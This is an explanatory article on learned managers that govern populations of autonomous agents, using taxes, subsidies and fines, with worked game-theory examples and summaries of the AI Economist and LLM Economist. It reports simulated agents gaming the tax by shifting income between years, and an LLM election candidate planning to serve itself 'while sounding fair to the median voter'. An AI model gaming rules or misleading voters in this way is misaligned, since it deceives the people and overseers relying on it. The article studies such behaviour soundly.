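# Learned managers over populations of autonomous agents: two-layer governance of multi-agent systems

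## What a learned manager over autonomous agents is

In a multi-agent system, many decision makers act in one environment: drivers on a road network, trading programs in a market, robots in a warehouse, or software assistants that work for different owners. A learned manager is a controller one level above them that changes the conditions under which they choose, such as a toll, a tax rate or each agent's share of a common resource. It learns from experience which changes serve the population as a whole. The agents keep their own goals and choose their own actions. In the AI Economist, for instance, a simulated planner learns income-tax rates for simulated workers who act in their own interest.

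Papers call this upper layer a planner, a principal, a mediator, a regulator or a governor, depending on their field. "Manager" covers all of these. The agents are the decision makers in the lower layer, and the manager's lever is whatever it can change.

Both layers usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) uses the Markov game, the standard model for several such learners at once. At every step, each agent sees part of the situation and picks an action, the actions together determine what happens next, and each agent receives its own reward. Each agent tries to maximize its total reward, with later rewards usually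 counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

In the same framework, the manager's actions are settings of the lever, and its reward comes from a social welfare function, which combines all the agents' outcomes into a single number. The simplest choice is the sum of their payoffs. A designer who cares about inequality would pick a function that gives extra weight to the worst-off agents.

### Hierarchies of obedient workers

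In most hierarchies of software agents, by contrast, the lower layer has hardly any goals except those it gets from above. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) gives a clear example. In its main task, a "speaker" can see which of several colored landmarks is the right destination but cannot move, while a "listener" can move but does not know where to go. Ahilan and Dayan made the speaker the manager. Its message picks out a landmark and sets the listener's reward, which falls as the listener gets farther from that landmark, whether or not it is the right one. Only the manager earns reward for the true task.

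The hierarchy outperformed two other methods. With one listener and 12 landmarks, it scored −7.79 per episode, where closer to zero is better. Agents that all received the same reward and could draw on one another's observations during training scored −15.96. Agents that shared the reward but trained separately scored −19.32. With ten listeners and six landmarks, the hierarchy scored −8.96, while both other methods scored worse than the −18.95 that agents get by simply heading for the middle of the landmarks.

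The gain comes from the workers' obedience. Ahilan and Dayan explain that a manager that sets the workers' rewards makes their behavior predictable, and can then learn how to use them. They also trained the workers before the manager began to learn, and made the manager hold each message for 8 of an episode's 25 steps so that the worker had time to act on it. In a second task, where three workers had to cover three targets, the workers kept a small interest of their own. Only they were penalized for collisions, so each had to weigh reaching the manager's target against avoiding collisions. For cases where the goals of the two layers diverge further, Ahilan and Dayan point to principal-agent theory, the economics of delegating work to people with interests of their own.

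In many other hierarchies, the manager assigns tasks instead of using rewards. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) describes the traditional design, in which a central planner computes task assignments and sends commands to executor agents. In the contract net protocol of 1980, a looser variant, a manager announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the best bidder gets it. Many systems built from language models rely on commands. One model, the orchestrator, splits a job into pieces and passes each to a subagent, which it calls much as a program calls a function.

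These designs differ from a manager over autonomous agents in what would happen if the manager were switched off. A feudal worker would have no goal except avoiding collisions, and an orchestrator's subagent would sit idle. Taxpayers would keep working, and might well work more without the tax. A manager cannot get its results by instructing agents like these, so it has to predict how they will respond when it changes whatever it controls.

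### Roots in economics and in artificial societies

Economists have studied this problem for decades as mechanism design, the search for rules that produce a good outcome even when people pursue their own interests and may hide what they want. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid, which removes the reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, explain that the field has turned to learning because exact solutions are hard to find beyond simple cases, and even the auction with two bidders and two items is only partly solved.

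Computer scientists approached the problem through rules. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed "social laws" that restrict in advance what agents may do, such as a rule that every robot keeps to the right of the path. A good law leaves each robot's programmer as much freedom as possible while ruling out collisions. Esteva (2004), in *Engineering Open Multi-Agent Systems as Electronic Institutions*, presented tools for building electronic institutions, which are explicit rules on what agents may do when they interact. d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, in *Communicating Open Systems*, treat electronic institutions as the software counterpart of human ones.

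In most of this work, people wrote the rules by hand. *Self-adaptation in Autonomic Electronic Institutions through Case-Based Reasoning*, by Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, was an early step toward a learned manager. It describes institutions that adjust their own regulations as the population of self-interested agents changes.

The theory of social laws also assumed that agents obey, a gap that Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out. If different people design the agents, obeying a given law may be irrational for some of them. Any account of a manager over autonomous agents therefore has to include the agents' own calculations about whether to obey.

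### The nested problem

Write μ for the manager's policy, πᵢ for the policy of agent i, and π₋ᵢ for the policies of all the other agents. Let uᵢ be the total reward that agent i can expect, and W the social welfare function. The manager's problem is then:

choose μ to maximize W(u₁(μ, π), …, uₙ(μ, π))

subject to: for every agent i, πᵢ maximizes uᵢ(μ, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

The second line is a set of maximization problems, one for each agent, nested inside the manager's own. A policy that solves agent i's problem is a best response, meaning that it serves the agent best given what the manager and the other agents do. Since the manager's policy μ appears in every agent's problem, changing it can change every agent's best response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the same structure for a government that announces a policy and a large population that optimizes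 in response.

Game theorists call the solution a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits first, expecting the followers to best-respond. Gerstgrasser and Parkes illustrate it with two people who want to dine together but have different favorite restaurants. Each gets 2 if they eat together at their own favorite, 1 if they eat together at the other's, and 0 if they eat apart. If neither leads, eating together at either restaurant is an equilibrium. If one commits to their favorite first, the other's best response is to join them and get 1 instead of 0. The leader loses this advantage if they could still change their mind.

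With many agents the constraint is harder to satisfy, because the agents must best-respond to one another as well as to the manager, and may have several ways to do so. Gerstgrasser and Parkes therefore define the equilibrium relative to an "oracle", a procedure that returns the agents' collective response to any policy the manager adopts. The choice of oracle matters because two managers with the same controls can get different results if their agents settle on different responses.

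A learned manager starts without a formula for these responses, so it has to try a policy, let the agents adapt, and observe what happens. This causes non-stationarity, meaning that each learner's problem changes as the other learners change. The manager adjusts the tax rate in response to the agents' behavior while the agents are still adapting to earlier rates. Tacchetti and colleagues note that if the two sides adapt at similar speeds, the manager's policy always suits the way the agents used to behave.

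The usual remedy is time-scale separation: the manager changes its policy more slowly than the agents adapt to it. In the strict version, the agents train in an inner loop until they settle, after every update of the manager in an outer loop. Gerstgrasser and Parkes show that the manager's optimal policy and the agents' responses then form a Stackelberg equilibrium, if the agents reach their best responses and the manager's score counts only their behavior after that point. Several well-known systems do not meet these conditions, including the AI Economist, whose agents do not train to convergence. However, Gerstgrasser and Parkes also prove that a manager using reinforcement learning can fail if the agents switch to their best responses immediately, so that it never observes them adapting.

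### A subsidy and a fine in the prisoner's dilemma

A game with two agents and two actions can show what a manager can do and how it can harm the agents. Each agent either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting is dominant because it gives an agent 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Two self-interested agents therefore end up with 1 each. This is a social dilemma, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do so.

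A manager can tip the balance by paying agents to cooperate or by fining them for defecting. Either amount only has to exceed the temptation of 1. With 1.1, an agent's payoffs become:

| The agent | The other agent | No manager | Subsidy of 1.1 for cooperating | Fine of 1.1 for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 4.1 | 3 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| defects | cooperates | 4 | 4 | 2.9 |
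| defects | defects | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |

With either the subsidy or the fine, cooperating beats defecting whatever the other agent does, so both agents cooperate. In the nested problem, the lever is a single number, and the agents' best responses switch from defecting to cooperating when it passes 1. If social welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs, minus what the manager pays out and plus what it collects, it rises from 2 to 6 in both cases, so a manager that maximizes it has no reason to prefer one lever over the other. Under the subsidy, the agents receive 8.2 in total, including 2.2 from the manager. Under the fine, they receive 6, and no money changes hands because nobody defects.

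Besides the extra 1.1, the agents have another reason to prefer the subsidy to the fine, which is its effect on their guaranteed payoff, the most that an agent can secure for itself whatever the others do. Without a manager, this is 1, since a defector never gets less than that. The subsidy raises it to 1.1, because a cooperator now gets at least the subsidy. The fine lowers it to 0, because a cooperator may meet a defector and get nothing, and a defector may get −0.1. Both agents receive 3 under the fine if they cooperate as planned, so the lower guarantee matters only if one of them defects anyway, because it malfunctions or is still learning. The other then gets at most 0, whereas without a manager it could have secured 1.

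Economists usually require such schemes to meet a different condition, individual rationality, which means that no agent is worse off taking part than staying out. If staying out means playing the original game for a payoff of 1 each, the subsidy meets this condition with a payoff of 4.1, and the fine meets it with a payoff of 3, provided the other agent responds to the fine as predicted.

The subsidy does need a budget. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) worked out the smallest budget for an outside party that cannot forbid actions or demand payments, and can only promise money to agents who believe it will pay. To make a chosen outcome dominant, this party must pay each agent what that agent could gain by deviating alone, which here comes to (4 − 3) + (4 − 3) = 2. It can do this by promising exactly 1 to each agent if both cooperate, and more than 1 to a cooperator whose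 partner defects, which it never has to pay because both agents cooperate.

When the desired outcome is already an equilibrium, the outside party can bring it about without paying anything. Monderer and Tennenholtz give the example of two users who must each choose between a fast and a slow server. Either server runs at half speed if both users pick it. The outside party promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast server, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The first user now does better on the fast server whatever the second does, and the second does better on the slow server whatever the first does, so they choose different servers and neither payment is due. Inducing cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does cost money, because cooperation there is not an equilibrium.

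Costs of this kind can make a manager switch between rewards and penalties. Tacchetti and colleagues describe an experiment in which a planner, trained by reinforcement learning, could reward or penalize players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, at a cost to itself. The planner first learned to reward cooperation, but as cooperation spread, the rewards became expensive and it switched to punishing defection. The mixed policy strongly promoted cooperation. In the one-round game above, the same switch would lower each agent's guaranteed payoff from just above 1 to 0, while welfare, which again includes the manager's payments and receipts, would stay at 6.

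### Four tests of autonomy

Because the outcome alone can hide such differences, it helps to ask four separate questions about any manager. Do the agents keep their own goals? Do they keep all their actions? Can they decline the manager's intervention? And is the information they act on undistorted? Five ways of getting two agents to cooperate in the same prisoner's dilemma give five different sets of answers:

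| What the manager does | Own goals | All actions | Option to decline | Undistorted information | Guaranteed payoff | Each agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1.1 for cooperating | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Fines defectors 1.1 | yes | yes | no | yes | 0 | 3 |
| Makes defection impossible | yes | no | no | yes | 3 | 3 |
| Announces a fine that does not exist | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 | 3 |
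| Replaces each agent's reward with one for cooperating | no | yes | no | yes | does not apply | 3 |

The subsidy passes all four tests. An agent that doesn't want it can defect and get the same payoff as before. The fine doesn't change agents' goals, actions or information, but an agent can't opt out of it and return to the old payoffs. A manager could fix this by making the fine binding only if both agents sign up for it, which is the idea behind opt-in mediators.

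A ban on defection takes away one of the agents' actions but gives them the highest guaranteed payoff, because neither has to fear that the other will defect. Shoham and Tennenholtz saw the same tradeoff in their traffic rules, which restrict what each robot may do but let it rely on how the others will behave. The agents benefit only if the ban is effective, since an agent that obeys while its partner defects gets 0.

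Lying takes the fewest resources. If both agents believe in a fine of 1.1, they cooperate as they would under a real one. They still have every action and every original payoff, and neither would be fined for defecting, but they don't know that. The last row is the feudal design described earlier. Agents rewarded only for cooperating will cooperate, but they are pursuing the manager's goal instead of their own.

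A manager can pass one test and fail another because each test concerns a different part of an agent's decision: its goals, its available actions, the consequences of refusing, and its beliefs. A lever usually changes only one or two of these. The tests also give only a yes or a no, so a fine of 1,000 passes the test on actions as easily as a fine of 1.1, although no sensible agent would ever defect under the larger fine. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, distinguish agents that an outside authority forces to comply from "norm-aware" agents, which decide for themselves after weighing their goals, the penalty and the chance of enforcement. With a large enough penalty and certain enforcement, this distinction stops mattering in practice. The guaranteed payoff, by contrast with the tests, measures how far the manager has worsened an agent's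 position.

Passing all four tests also does not mean that the agents are better off. Suppose that two agents earn 3 each if they hunt together, that one who hunts alone earns 0, and that one who stays home earns 1 whatever the other does. Hunting together and staying home are both equilibria. A manager whose objective is to keep them home can promise an extra 3 to any agent that stays home while the other hunts. If the other agent hunts, staying home now earns 4 and hunting earns 3. If the other stays home, staying home earns 1 and hunting earns 0. Both agents therefore stay home, and the manager never has to pay. The agents have kept their goals, their actions, their freedom to ignore the offer and a true picture of the game, and their guaranteed payoff is still 1, but each earns only 1 when they could have earned 3 by hunting together.

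## Taxes: the AI Economist and the LLM Economist

Like the fine in the prisoner's dilemma, an income tax lowers the payoff of an action, in this case earning money, and agents can't opt out of it. But the revenue can go back to the agents, so a tax can also move wealth from rich agents to poor ones. Higher rates redistribute more of each coin earned but give agents less reason to earn it. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a manager to set tax rates under this tradeoff in a small simulated economy.

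### An economy of gatherers and builders

The economy, called Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid on which four or ten agents move around, collect wood and stone, and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's fixed skill. Agents can also sell materials to one another on an open market for up to 10 coins a unit. A run lasts 1,000 steps, or ten tax years of 100 steps each.

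Every action costs labor. Building a house costs 2.1 units, moving or gathering costs 0.21, and trading costs 0.05. If C is the number of coins an agent owns and L is all the labor it has spent so far, its utility is:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L, with η = 0.23

The exponent makes each extra coin worth less than the one before. One more coin adds about 0.35 to the utility of an agent with 100 coins, but only 0.20 to that of an agent with 1,000. Each agent learns to maximize its own utility, and the agents divide the labor although no rule requires it. Unskilled builders learn to gather and sell materials, while skilled builders learn to buy materials and build.

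The manager, or "social planner", sets the tax at the start of each year. There are seven income brackets with fixed boundaries, and the manager picks a marginal rate for each one, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. A marginal rate applies only to the part of an agent's income that lies within the bracket. All agents face the same rates. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and divides the revenue equally, so that an agent with income z is left with:

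z − T(z) + (1/N) × (total tax paid by all agents)

where T(z) is the tax due on an income of z and N is the number of agents.

Suppose one of four agents owns 1,000 coins and could earn 20 more by building a house. Without a tax, the house would add about 4.1 to its utility, well above the 2.1 units of labor that building requires. At a marginal rate of 70%, the agent keeps 6 coins and gets back a quarter of the 14 it pays in tax, for a total of 9.5. These add only 1.9 to its utility, so it does better to stop building.

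The manager sees how many coins and materials each agent holds, the market's prices and trades, and the previous year's incomes, but not the agents' skill. A tax authority that could see skill might charge skilled agents a fixed sum however little they worked, which would raise money without reducing the reward for building another house. This manager can only tax income, which depends on effort as well as skill.

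Zheng and colleagues trained managers for two different social welfare functions. The first, which they call utilitarian, is an average of the agents' utilities with weights inversely proportional to income, so poor agents count the most. The second is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is:

1 − (N / (N − 1)) × Gini index

The Gini index is the standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if all agents own the same amount and 0 if one agent owns everything. If four agents own 40, 60, 100 and 300 coins, equality is about 0.45, and the product of equality and total coins is about 227. If each agent owned 60 coins, the product would be 240. The objective therefore scores the second economy higher, although it has less than half as many coins and only the poorest agent is richer in it. The objective also ignores labor, so exhausting work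 counts the same as easy work that earns the same amount.

The two objectives also require different information to train the manager. Equality times productivity can be calculated from the agents' coins. The utilitarian objective requires every agent's utility, which depends partly on labor that the manager does not observe. A simulation can compute the utilities and pass the manager the resulting reward, but a real tax authority would have to estimate the utilities.

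### Training both layers together

Untrained agents act almost at random. They spend labor on moving and gathering but seldom finish a house, so they can easily learn to do nothing. High taxes have the same effect, and a manager that is still exploring will often set them, so it would be learning from an economy in which nobody works. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) explain in an earlier version of *The AI Economist* that training the manager against agents with fixed behavior would not help either, because the effect of a tax policy depends on how people change their behavior in response.

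The AI Economist staggers the two layers using a curriculum, a gradual increase in difficulty. In the first phase, agents train without taxes while the penalty for working gradually rises to its full level. Taxes begin in the second phase, which lasts a billion steps. The highest rate the manager may set starts at 10% and reaches 100% after 27 million steps.

A second device, entropy regularization, adds a bonus to the manager's objective for the entropy, or randomness, of its policy. This keeps the manager from settling on one choice too early. At the start of the second phase, the bonus is so large that the manager sets nearly random taxes. The agents can see the current rates, so they learn how to respond to many different schedules. The bonus then shrinks over 50 million steps, and the manager starts to optimize against agents that have already learned to respond. *Large Legislative Models*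 (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) interprets the first two stages as pretraining an oracle in Gerstgrasser and Parkes's sense.

After that, both layers learn at the same time, but the manager learns more slowly. Each round of training updates the agents' shared neural network 40 times and the manager's network 4 times, and the manager's learning rate is one third of the agents'. This time-scale separation is too mild to guarantee a Stackelberg equilibrium.

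### Comparison with the Saez formula

The main benchmark is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal tax rate at each income z, for an economy in which everyone decides once how much to work:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) × e(z))

G(z) is the weight that the social welfare function gives to people who earn more than z. The tax rate is high when this weight is low. The term a(z) is large when there is a lot of income at z compared with the number of people above it, so a tax there discourages many people and collects from few. The last term, e(z), is the elasticity of income, which is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1%. The first two terms follow from the distribution of incomes and the chosen weights, but the elasticity has to be estimated.

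Zheng and colleagues first tested their method in a one-step economy where the formula should be right. Each of 100 agents chose how many hours to work, at hourly wages between about 1 and 159. They did not trade, and no agent's best choice depended on what the others did. Although the manager was not given the formula, it learned tax rates that closely matched the formula's, with no statistically significant difference in welfare. Having no tax, or using a version of the US federal schedule, did much worse.

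Zheng and colleagues report that the learned taxes beat the Saez taxes in Gather-Trade-Build. With four agents, utilitarian welfare was 8% higher and equality times productivity was 12% higher. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

On equality times productivity, the US schedule often did better than the Saez taxes, especially with ten agents, so 8.6% may overstate the learned taxes' lead over the best alternative. On one of the maps divided in two by water, the learned taxes had no significant advantage over the US schedule on this objective. But the comparison favored Saez in one way, because Zheng and colleagues tried many elasticity values and kept the one that gave the highest welfare, rather than using an estimate. The 2020 version, which did use an estimate, reported a larger gain of 16%, although other details of the economy also differed.

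Zheng and colleagues estimated elasticity in the usual way, by training agents under flat taxes at various rates and comparing their total incomes. With four agents, the estimate was about 0.87, but a search over elasticities found that the Saez taxes produced the most welfare when the formula used a value of about 3. If G is 0.25 and a is 2, for example, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the formula's tax rate from 30% to 11%.

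Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to trade. Only the most skilled builder reaches the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. When the rate in that bracket rises, the builder buys fewer materials, prices and sales fall, and the gatherers earn less, even though their incomes are far below the bracket. The Saez formula assumes that one person's response to a tax leaves everyone else's income unchanged. An inflated elasticity can partly compensate for this by lowering the rates, but a manager that learns from the whole economy accounts directly for the gatherers' losses.

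With four agents, the tax rates that the AI Economist learned were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and low in the brackets on either side, whereas US rates rise with income. Under this schedule, the most skilled agent transferred 46% more wealth to the others than under the other schedules, and the less skilled agents earned 9% more from trading. Zheng and colleagues write that the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of these schedules. That would be a serious drawback in a real tax code, because taxpayers and courts expect tax rules to come with reasons.

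### Agents that game the tax

Agents with high incomes also learned to pay less tax by alternating between years of high and low income. Suppose that income up to 40 coins is untaxed, income between 40 and 160 is taxed at 50%, and income above 160 is taxed at 10%. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 60 coins a year, or 120 in total. If it earns nothing in the first year and 320 coins in the second, half of its income is taxed at 10%, and it pays 60 + 16 = 76 coins in total.

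This only works if the rates fall somewhere as income rises. The agents did not do it under the US schedule, where a bunched income would face higher rates. Nobody programmed the strategy. The manager's welfare gains are net of the losses it caused, because the agents were gaming the tax while the manager was learning. A manager trained on agents that always work the same amount could not have learned to allow for it.

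According to Rawat, the welfare results are "suggestive rather than decisive", because they depend on the choice of social welfare function and on agents that are limited to the simulated actions and can't, for example, hide income or move abroad. Rawat also describes a 2024 system by Mi and colleagues that extends the approach to 10,000 households in an economy calibrated to US data. There, too, learned taxes outperformed classical methods, and households learned to avoid tax.

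Gasztowtt and colleagues later replaced everything the AI Economist's manager observes with constant values, and it performed just as well in Gather-Trade-Build. They found the same for MetaGrad, which trains a manager by differentiating through the agents' own learning steps. So once the manager has found good tax rates for this economy, it can keep them fixed without observing the agents. More information about the agents may still help it find better rates. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), a manager with a learned model of the agents achieved about the same productivity as one trained without a model, and significantly more equality. That experiment also had four agents whose skills the manager could not see.

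### A test with human participants

The 2020 version includes an experiment with people in place of the agents. Zheng and colleagues recruited US participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of four. Each participant controlled one character in a five-minute game and received a bonus proportional to the character's utility. They played under four tax systems in random order: no tax, the US schedule, the Saez taxes and a schedule from the AI Economist.

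The game was simpler than the simulation. Only building counted as labor, and participants could not trade because none of the trading interfaces that Zheng and colleagues tried was usable enough. For the learned taxes, the researchers used a single fixed schedule, nicknamed "Camelback" for its shape, which they picked from the schedules that had done at least as well as the alternatives with simulated agents. They did not retrain it, but they divided the bracket boundaries by three because people earned less than the simulated agents.

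The manager was trained to maximize equality times productivity. In a first batch of 51 games, the learned schedule did about as well on this objective as the Saez taxes and significantly better than no tax. In a second batch of 60 games, it scored significantly higher than all three alternatives on welfare weighted toward the poor.

The experiment therefore did not reproduce the main advantage over Saez that the simulations had shown. Participants could not sell anything, so the experiment could hardly have reproduced it through the mechanism that Zheng and colleagues later emphasized, in which taxes on rich builders reduce the incomes of the gatherers who sell to them. The tax schedule never changed, so the experiment also did not test a manager that learns while people respond to it. People behaved differently from the simulated agents, often blocking one another's access to materials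 or trapping each other in corners.

Zheng and colleagues also excluded 14 games in which the group earned fewer than 1,000 coins, to remove games with connection problems or inactive players. But a tax can itself make people stop working, so this cutoff could also remove evidence of some of the harm that the experiment was meant to detect. The experiment does show that a schedule learned entirely from simulated agents can work reasonably well for people in a similar game.

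### Language models as taxpayers and tax authority

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces both layers with language models. Its 100 workers are copies of one model, each with a written persona such as a schoolteacher, retail clerk or startup founder. A worker's skill comes from a distribution fitted to US census data. At each step, the worker chooses to work from 0 to 100 hours a week, and its income is its skill multiplied by its hours. There is no map or trade, so workers affect one another only through the tax revenue, which is again shared equally among everyone.

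In one version of the economy, utility depends only on income and labor, much as in the AI Economist. In another, each worker's model also judges whether the persona would be satisfied with its taxes, and dissatisfied workers lose a fixed amount of utility. One model judged that its persona, an entrepreneur with an income of about $180,000, was satisfied because it kept 68% of its next dollar, above its target of 65%.

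The manager is also a language model, and its weights never change. It learns within its prompt, which contains summaries of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best tax rates so far. Once per tax year, it can raise or lower each rate by up to 20 percentage points. Its instructions are to try different rates at first and later to settle on those that worked best. The workers also learn within their prompts, which can include a message that working fewer hours has lowered their utility and that they should therefore work more.

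Karten and colleagues varied the length of the tax year, which determines how long the workers can adapt before the rates change again:

| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Welfare, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 90.0% |

This looks like direct evidence for time-scale separation, but the runs also differed in total length. The manager could revise its taxes about 39 times in the first run and about 47 times in the fourth, while the workers had only 310 steps in which to learn in the first run and 6,000 in the fourth. The table alone therefore doesn't show whether the workers needed longer years or more practice. A separate measurement supports the first explanation. After a change in taxes, the workers' utility shifted rapidly at first and stopped changing noticeably within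 120 steps. With a year of 8 steps, the manager would be judging each tax schedule by the behavior of workers who had barely begun to respond to it.

The wording of the manager's prompt mattered about as much. A manager told both to explore and to settle on good rates reached 84.9% of the optimum. Without the instruction to explore, it reached 77.9%. Without the instruction to settle, it kept experimenting and reached 63.0%, almost as bad as a manager that gave workers no time to adapt.

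Saez taxes did better than the language model's taxes in both of the comparisons that *LLM Economist* reports in detail, although its abstract describes an improvement over Saez taxes. With seven brackets and workers who could be dissatisfied, the language model's taxes raised welfare by 93% over the US schedule, and the Saez approach raised it by 114%. The Saez approach started from the language model's schedule and searched for improvements nearby, so its result was not independent of the language model. Welfare in this version includes a penalty for dissatisfaction, and for the worker whose utility the paper plots, nearly all of that penalty had disappeared by the end. Part of the gain over the US schedule may therefore reflect taxes that the personas approve of rather than more income or leisure.

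Most of these results come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model that is far weaker than current ones. In the same economy, Llama reached 90.0% of the optimum, while GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 97.8% and GPT-4o reached 98.2%. Llama's 10% shortfall therefore comes more from the model than from the method.

### Voting for a new manager

Karten and colleagues also let the workers replace the manager. At the end of each tax year, candidates publish their reasoning and a proposed tax schedule, and the workers elect one by majority vote. The manager is then a worker with its own interests. In one sample platform, a candidate planned to keep its own gains high "while sounding fair to the median voter".

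In a society of three workers, two of them repeatedly elected each other. Each had a utility of around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. With 100 workers, the manager changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when a candidate with a very good tax schedule won and drifted when one with a poor schedule did. Karten and colleagues conclude that elections can outperform a fixed optimal tax when workers want different things. These observations come from single runs, so they show how such a system can behave more than how often it behaves that way. Other work, on dividing a common pool among people, uses human votes to train the manager rather than to remove it.

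### Cheaper search with a language model

Language models can also greatly reduce trial and error. In the experiments of Gasztowtt and colleagues, a language model proposes the manager's policy while the agents still learn by reinforcement learning. The prompt describes the problem and lists earlier proposals with their results. For each new proposal, the agents start from the same pretrained behavior, and the researchers measure welfare only after the agents have adapted. This keeps the time scales of the manager and the agents strictly separate.

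In one test game, seven agents picked apples that grew back more slowly when fewer were left, and the manager taxed agents according to how many they had picked recently. GPT-4o mini found good tax rates after about 12 proposals, while the AI Economist's method needed nearly 1,000, and both reached similar welfare. In a second game, agents had to leave the apples to clean a river, and the manager could pay them to do it. The AI Economist did better in this game, with an average of 43.9 apples per agent against 35.6 for GPT-4o mini and 39.2 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The language models tended not to offer very high payments for cleaning, and in both games they tended to make small changes to earlier proposals and stop improving.

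Part of this speed came from what the models already knew, since they did significantly worse without a description of the problem. The choice of comparison also matters, because a very simple algorithm matched or beat the AI Economist in two of the three games. That algorithm usually repeats the best policy so far and sometimes tries a random one. Much of the complexity of reinforcement learning may be unnecessary when the manager has only a few rates to set.

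### What taxpayers keep, and what they can't refuse

Both tax systems pass three of the four autonomy tests. Taxes change what agents earn but not what they want, and agents that shift income between years to avoid tax are clearly still pursuing their own goals. The agents also keep all their actions, although this test is as lenient here as it was with large fines. Rates can reach 100%, and an extra house then earns its builder only an equal share of the tax on it. The information is accurate because the agents see the real rates that apply to them. In the version with elections, accuracy depends on what the candidates write.

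The agents cannot decline the tax and can avoid it only by earning less. An idle agent loses nothing, since it pays no tax and still receives its share of the revenue, but a productive agent can lose a lot. In the LLM Economist, a worker's income before tax does not depend on anyone else, so without a manager the worker is guaranteed all of it. With a manager, the worker is guaranteed only what remains after tax, plus the 1% of its own payment that it gets back if the other 99 workers earn nothing. Its guaranteed payoff therefore falls by almost the full amount of the tax, unless it can reduce the loss by working less. Elections do not change this, because the worker outvoted by the other two still had to pay.

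Neither the AI Economist nor the LLM Economist tests individual rationality, meaning whether each agent is at least as well off taking part as staying out. In Gather-Trade-Build, the agent most likely to be better off staying out is the most skilled builder, which pays more in tax than it gets back. If it could leave, the others would lose its tax payments and their best customer. A manager that faced this threat might have to set lower top tax rates, but neither of these managers had to learn what its most productive agents would accept.

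## Payments that steer agents while they learn

An agent that learns by trial and error responds to a payment only after it has updated its policy. A manager that judges each payment by the welfare of the same round therefore measures the payment's cost but not its effect on the agent's behavior. The AI Economist treated the agents' learning as a black box and relied on a curriculum to cope. A manager can instead include the agents' learning in its calculation and choose payments based on how they will change the agents' policies.

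### Looking one learning step ahead

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, built such a manager for simple games. It watches the agents play and then rewards or fines each of them. Write θᵢ for the numbers that define agent i's policy and θₚ for those that define the manager's. Let Vᵢ be the payoff agent i expects from the game, Vᵢᵖ the payment it expects from the manager, and V the sum of all the Vᵢ, which is the welfare the manager wants to maximize. Each agent learns by taking a small step in the direction that most increases its total income:

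Δθᵢ = ηᵢ ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ)

Here ηᵢ is the size of the step, and the gradient ∇ᵢ is the rate of change with respect to θᵢ. The manager cannot improve V directly, because V leaves out the payments and depends only on how the agents play. It therefore maximizes welfare as it will be after the agents' next step. For small steps, this is approximately:

V(θ) + Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∇ᵢV

The manager's policy affects this sum only through the payments, so its own learning step is:

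Δθₚ = ηₚ Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV

For each agent, the rule multiplies the effect of the payments on the agent's next learning step by the effect of that step on welfare.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose the manager controls only a payment s for cooperating. An agent that switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 and gives the other agent 3, so welfare rises by 2. The agent learns to cooperate only if s exceeds 1, but the manager's learning rule does not need this threshold as an input. The rule keeps raising s because a higher s pushes the agents toward cooperation, which raises welfare. To keep s from growing forever, Baumann and colleagues capped each payment at 3 and added a small penalty on the total amount of payments.

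They tested the manager on the prisoner's dilemma and two other social dilemmas. In Chicken, exploiting a cooperator pays, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. In Stag Hunt, defecting pays only if the other agent defects too. The agents began by cooperating a quarter of the time and trained for 4,000 rounds. In some runs, the researchers then switched the manager off and let the agents train for another 4,000. The table gives the final probability that both agents cooperate, averaged over ten runs:

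| Game | No manager | With the manager | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation survived in Stag Hunt because it is already an equilibrium there and the agents only needed help to reach it, but it collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma. Results in Chicken varied widely from run to run, but there was less room for improvement. Even without a manager, welfare was 5.44 out of a possible 6, because one agent usually cooperated while the other exploited it.

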